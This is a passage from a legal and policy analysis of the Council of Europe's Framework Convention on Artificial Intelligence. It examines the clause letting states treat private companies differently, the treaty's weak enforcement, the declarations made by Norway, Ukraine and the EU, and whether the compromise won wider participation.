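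Article 23 does not expressly give the Conference the power to review compliance. Ævarsdóttir would have preferred an express power, but thinks that the powers to identify problems and make recommendations provide a sufficient basis for doing so. Stoyanova more cautiously finds that they "arguably" entail some oversight. How the Conference uses these powers will depend largely on its member governments. PACE hopes that peer pressure will lead to stronger rules over time, but governments that have themselves chosen other measures have little reason to press each other.

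Article 26 requires each party to have at least one independent and impartial domestic mechanism with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance with the treaty. This includes compliance with the duty in subparagraph (b), so a state cannot avoid oversight of its private-sector measures by choosing the looser option. The mechanism's practical value is less certain, because it oversees the treaty's obligations "as given effect by the Parties". If a government carries out its duty through a voluntary code, the mechanism may have little more than the code to enforce.

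Stoyanova describes how the drafters weakened this article. The first draft called for national supervisory authorities, whose procedures could lead to a ban on a system. Later drafts dropped the bans, then the word "authorities", and finally the reference to supervision. PACE asked for powers to investigate and to act on complaints, but the adopted article does not list them. By contrast, Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised data protection convention, provides for authorities that can issue decisions on violations and impose administrative sanctions.

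The treaty has no court. Under Article 29, parties that disagree about its meaning must seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice, so one government could take another to court only if both agreed. The treaty also gives individuals no international complaints procedure.

The critics are right that nobody can compel a party to do more at the international level, but the choice about companies does not cause this. The same weak enforcement applies to public authorities and to states that choose full application. The choice does make the weakness matter more, because the Conference can compare a state's report with the specific requirements of Articles 14 to 16 only if those articles apply to the state's companies. Otherwise it can compare the report only with the general duty to address risks.

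### The same harm in different states

As with the rejected job applicant, the treaty's requirements after the same harm can differ depending on which choice a person's country has made. The EDPS had wanted a common legal framework and a "level playing field" for those who build and use AI, but the clause guarantees neither. Before the final plenary, Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch warned that exempting companies from the first international rulebook on AI would send "a dangerous signal". That is a prediction about later treaties, and the critics offer no evidence for it.

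The usual reply is that framework treaties are meant to allow variation. PACE accepted that the drafters had to accommodate different legal traditions, and Hoxtell counts the treaty's flexible principles among its strengths, though he expects its private-sector exemptions to limit its effectiveness. This reply justifies different means of reaching the same goals, but it does not explain why Chapters II to VI should be optional for companies. Option A would have covered both sectors within a framework treaty.

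Defenders can also say that governments may strengthen the treaty later. Any state can amend its declaration on its own, and the preamble allows for further agreements on specific issues. A formal amendment would be much harder. Under Article 28, every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect, so a single government could block the removal of the choice.

Older Council of Europe treaties give some grounds for optimism. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director who criticised the final text, said that committees similar to the planned Conference had helped turn the Council's data protection and cybercrime conventions into global benchmarks. Rotenberg reports that the cybercrime convention has 76 parties and that nine states outside the Council of Europe have ratified the original data protection convention, Convention 108. But Convention 108 has covered the public and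 private sectors since 1981, and its major modernisation came only in 2018. Its history shows that a treaty can gain members and stronger rules, but not that states will give up an option to treat companies differently.

### What human rights law already requires

Another reply is that people do not depend on the AI treaty for protection against companies. All members of the Council of Europe are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, and the European Court of Human Rights has long held that states must protect people from abuse by private actors. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), it found a violation because the national courts had not adequately protected an employee whose private employer monitored his messages. Subparagraph (b) preserves this duty by barring states from derogating from their human rights obligations.

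PACE cited the same case law against the clause, arguing that treating the public and private sectors unequally conflicts with states' duty to protect. This goes too far as a legal argument, because a state that chooses other appropriate measures still has that duty and may well fulfil it through ordinary legislation.

The applicant rejected by a CV-screening tool could, after trying the national courts, complain to the European Court that her state had failed to protect her. She would have little precedent to rely on, because the Court had not yet ruled on harm from AI systems when Stoyanova wrote in 2025. The closest cases on new technology that Stoyanova found concerned mass surveillance in Sweden and facial recognition in Russia, where the state itself was watching people. A 2020 feasibility study had proposed that a new treaty make states' broad duties to protect people more concrete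 for AI, but Stoyanova concludes that the Convention does not really do so.

She does think the principles in Chapter III can help courts develop human rights law, and the European Court often consults other Council of Europe treaties. The Convention could therefore indirectly influence what states must do about companies, even where a government has chosen not to apply it fully to them, but this benefit depends on future judgments.

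This reply is much weaker for people outside Europe. Nobody can bring a case against the United States, Canada or Japan before the European Court of Human Rights. All three are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the UN committee that monitors it also expects states to protect people from private abuse, but its findings do not bind states as court judgments do. Protection varies by region. Uruguay, for example, accepts the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The ban on derogation preserves the obligations a state already has, so it helps least where those obligations are few or hard to enforce.

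The duty in subparagraph (b) may be a more significant new commitment for such states than for European ones. But no court enforces it, and a government may give it little weight. Rotenberg quotes the US State Department describing the treaty as a baseline for "rights-respecting AI activities by governments".

### How far the claim holds

The treaty requires every party to address the risks companies create, report on its measures and provide for independent oversight, so the claim that it does nothing about companies is wrong. The clause does not repeal any existing law or release a state from its human rights obligations, so it is also misleading to say that the choice removes protection, unless one is comparing the final text with the early drafts.

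The claim that the treaty guarantees little beyond existing law is much stronger where a state chooses other appropriate measures. Paragraph 13 of the Explanatory Report, which Stoyanova quotes, supports this. The drafters explain there that the treaty creates no new rights but helps states implement existing ones through the binding obligations in Chapters II to VI. A state may decline to apply those chapters to its companies.

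## What states have declared, and whether the compromise won wider participation

By autumn 2026 the Convention had 21 signatories and one ratification, and it was not yet in force. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's public treaty register listed declarations about private actors from only three signatories: Norway, Ukraine and the EU. The other 18 may wait until they ratify to make theirs.

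### Who has signed and who has ratified

The EU and nine states, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, signed the convention on 5 September 2024. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025 and Switzerland in March. *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* (Wahl, 2025) reports that 16 states and the EU had signed after the first year, including five states from outside the Council of Europe. Four more states have signed since, most recently Albania on 15 June 2026, bringing the total to 21 signatories (Council of Europe, 2026). All four are Council of Europe members, so no state from outside has signed since Uruguay in September 2025.

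Within Europe the list of signatories is nearly complete. The EU signed on behalf of its 27 members, and 15 of the other 19 Council of Europe members have signed for themselves. (Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not.)

Only the EU has ratified the convention. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU then ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

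According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the treaty needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, and enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. The EU counts as one of the five but is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so the treaty still needs at least four more ratifications, three of them from members. Only one of those four could therefore come from the United States, Canada or Japan. Even if all four arrived in December 2026, the treaty would not enter into force before 1 April 2027.

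Until then, Article 3(1)(b) binds no one. The Conference of the Parties cannot meet, and the two-year period for a first report has not begun. Companies in the EU have to follow the AI Act regardless of the Convention, because it is EU law.

### The three declarations

On the day it signed, Norway declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors. The one-sentence declaration does not limit this commitment to any sector, type of system or implementing law. It does not specify how Norway will carry out the commitment, but critics can use it to measure Norwegian practice against every requirement in those chapters.

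Ukraine signed on 15 May 2025 and chose to take other appropriate measures. Its declaration mostly repeats the wording of Article 3(1)(b) and names no statute, regulator, code of practice or date. This probably satisfies the treaty, which requires a state to specify which of the two routes it will take, but the other parties may have to wait for Ukraine's first report to learn what the measures are. The declaration illustrates the critics' complaint about the lack of a definite minimum.

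The EU also chose full application, but in more qualified language. It will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union by implementing the AI Act. Other EU law "may also apply" and contribute. The Council of the European Union, which represents the EU's governments, included the same text in its *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025), well before ratification.

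Unlike Norway's sentence, the list of activities leaves some cases unclear. The Convention covers the whole life of an AI system, apart from most research and development on systems not yet available for use. A European firm that builds a hiring tool and sells it only in Brazil is not obviously placing it on the market, making it available or using it in the Union, so it is unclear whether the EU has promised anything about that firm.

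The phrase about the AI Act is better read as naming the EU's main tool for meeting its obligations under Chapters II to VI, which it owes in full. The phrase could also be read as limiting those obligations to what the Act provides. But the treaty offers two options and bans almost all reservations, and a promise to apply the chapters only as far as one regulation goes would look a lot like a reservation.

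### Whether the AI Act is enough

The Commission argued in its 2025 proposal that the AI Act covers the Convention's principles and obligations "to a large extent". It needed this finding because it wanted the EU to join without its member states, which the EU can do if its rules already largely cover the field. The Commission therefore went through shared themes, such as transparency, record-keeping and complaints, and did not look hard for gaps. It also relied on data protection, discrimination and product liability law, which suggests that the Act alone does not cover everything in the Convention.

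The difficulty is that the Act attaches most of its duties to particular categories of use. It bans some practices, lists others as high-risk and imposes much lighter duties on most remaining systems. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024 would protect the applicant whom the retailer's CV-screening tool rejected fairly well. It requires risk management and human oversight for such tools, lets her complain to an authority and gives her a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

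A private landlord might instead use a similar tool to score prospective tenants on their rental history. Choosing tenants is not on the list, so most of those duties would not apply unless the tool amounts to a credit check. Articles 14 and 15 of the Convention have no such list. They depend on whether the system significantly affects human rights, and a score that keeps someone out of housing may well do so.

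Other EU law fills part of this gap. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based *solely* on automated processing, but Article 14 of the Convention also covers decisions that a system "substantially informed". The EU's directive on racial equality applies to housing, but its directive on disability, age, religion and sexual orientation applies only to employment, so a tenant whom the tool scored lower because of a disability would have to rely on national law.

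The EU can reply that the Convention calls for proportionate measures, and that a list of high-risk uses is one way to grade them. But a use that is not on the list can still do the tenant serious harm.

The Act can also change. The Council of the European Union's *Consultation of the European Economic and Social Committee by the Council* (February 2026) concerned a proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to amend the Act and simplify its implementation. Because the EU's declaration relies on the Act, any cut or delay in the Act's duties reduces what the EU does to apply the Convention to companies, even though the declaration stays the same. If the duties on hiring tools began after the Convention took effect, the EU would have to rely on its other laws in the meantime.

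### What Switzerland plans for companies

Switzerland has not yet made a declaration, but its government decided in February 2025 to ratify the convention. *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention*, a summary by the law firm CMS, describes two plans the government considered. The minimal plan would put stronger obligations on the state than on companies, and the fuller one would put similar obligations on both, especially for transparency and risk assessment. CMS expects little direct effect on companies, except where rights such as privacy already bind private parties or where public bodies write the treaty's requirements into supplier contracts.

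The Swiss government is preparing a bill and non-binding measures. The bill will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The public consultation on it will take place in spring 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by OFCOM, the federal communications office. The non-binding measures are further along, and OFCOM has already produced a guide with ready-made text for company codes of conduct. The Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) reports a meeting at which the media and energy industries discussed regulating themselves. Participants broadly supported starting with such measures, since legislation usually takes several years.

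Existing Swiss law shows why the choice between the two options could matter. Companies must already assess the impact of data processing that poses a high risk to people. *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), a set of briefing papers from the Federal Office of Justice, explains that these assessments do not satisfy Article 16. They do not apply to AI systems that process no personal data, and they do not directly cover discrimination, particularly by private companies. A company that skips an assessment faces no immediate penalty, but the data protection commissioner can order it to do the assessment and threaten a fine of up to 250,000 francs.

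Under full application, Switzerland would have to close that gap for companies. If it chose other appropriate measures, it could argue that a voluntary code was enough. Courts would have limited means to settle that argument. The Bundesamt für Justiz's earlier *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* concludes that the Convention is addressed to states and that individuals generally cannot rely on it directly. Where a provision requires action but leaves the means open, a Swiss court could only call on the legislature to act.

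The United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the United States had made no declaration on private actors by October 2026 either. Hoxtell describes the British and American approach to AI regulation as light and focused on growth and national security, and Canada's as balancing innovation and regulation. Britain and the United States are therefore more likely to choose other appropriate measures, but neither has committed itself.

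### Flexibility as the price of participation

Defenders of the clause say it widened the treaty's membership. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, argued that the rules had to be "binding yet flexible" so that states could fit them to their own legal systems. Negotiators told Hoxtell that leaving companies out by default would attract governments that were unwilling or politically unable to regulate them. Even the Commission, which wanted companies covered, put broad participation ahead of an ambitious text with few members.

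The signatures fit well with the defence that the compromise won wider participation. All four governments that had resisted binding rules for companies signed. Canada and Japan did so on 11 February 2025, three weeks after President Trump took office, which suggests that they were not merely following the Biden administration. Hoxtell reports that Chile, Ecuador, Brazil, Ghana, South Korea and Cameroon, which were not among the original negotiators, have shown interest in becoming observers. None of this proves that the clause attracted these states, and interest in observer status falls well short of joining.

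Ratification is a harder test than signature, and no state had ratified the convention by October 2026. Only the EU had, and it had argued for wider coverage and already regulates companies under its own law. Hoxtell considers US ratification under the Trump administration highly unlikely. That judgement rests on one interview, but it is consistent with the fact that the administration rescinded the Biden executive order on which the American negotiating position had partly relied.

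A signature has some value before ratification. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Signing also lets a later government ratify without negotiating again. But the British, Canadian and Japanese signatures do not yet oblige those governments to do anything about companies, so Canada's signature gives no enforceable right to someone in Toronto rejected by a private employer's AI tool.

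Hoxtell expects enough ratifications for the treaty to enter into force, and thinks some governments may join to gain a say in the Conference of the Parties. The first parties will have unusual influence because they will write the Conference's rules of procedure, by consensus, within a year of entry into force. Early ratification by the EU and Norway could therefore help set a high standard for reports on companies, though Hoxtell warns that demanding too much disclosure might deter other states. The Commission wants 27 votes for the EU in the Conference. If it cannot get them, it will propose that the member states join alongside the EU.

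The clause has little effect in the EU and Norway, which chose to apply the treaty fully to companies. It weakens the treaty more in any state that would have accepted stricter terms but now uses the looser option. Ukraine may be such a state, and Switzerland could become one, but neither has said whether it would have accepted a treaty that covered companies in full.

Nobody can know how many states would have joined a stricter treaty, because the Council of Europe never opened one for signature. The United States threatened to stay out as part of a negotiation, and the Commission's offer of a temporary exemption was never really tested. Under a stricter treaty, the United States might have refused to sign, or it might have signed and then failed to ratify, in which case the concession would have made little difference to Americans so far. A stricter treaty might also have lost Britain,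 Canada and Japan, which could still ratify the present one.
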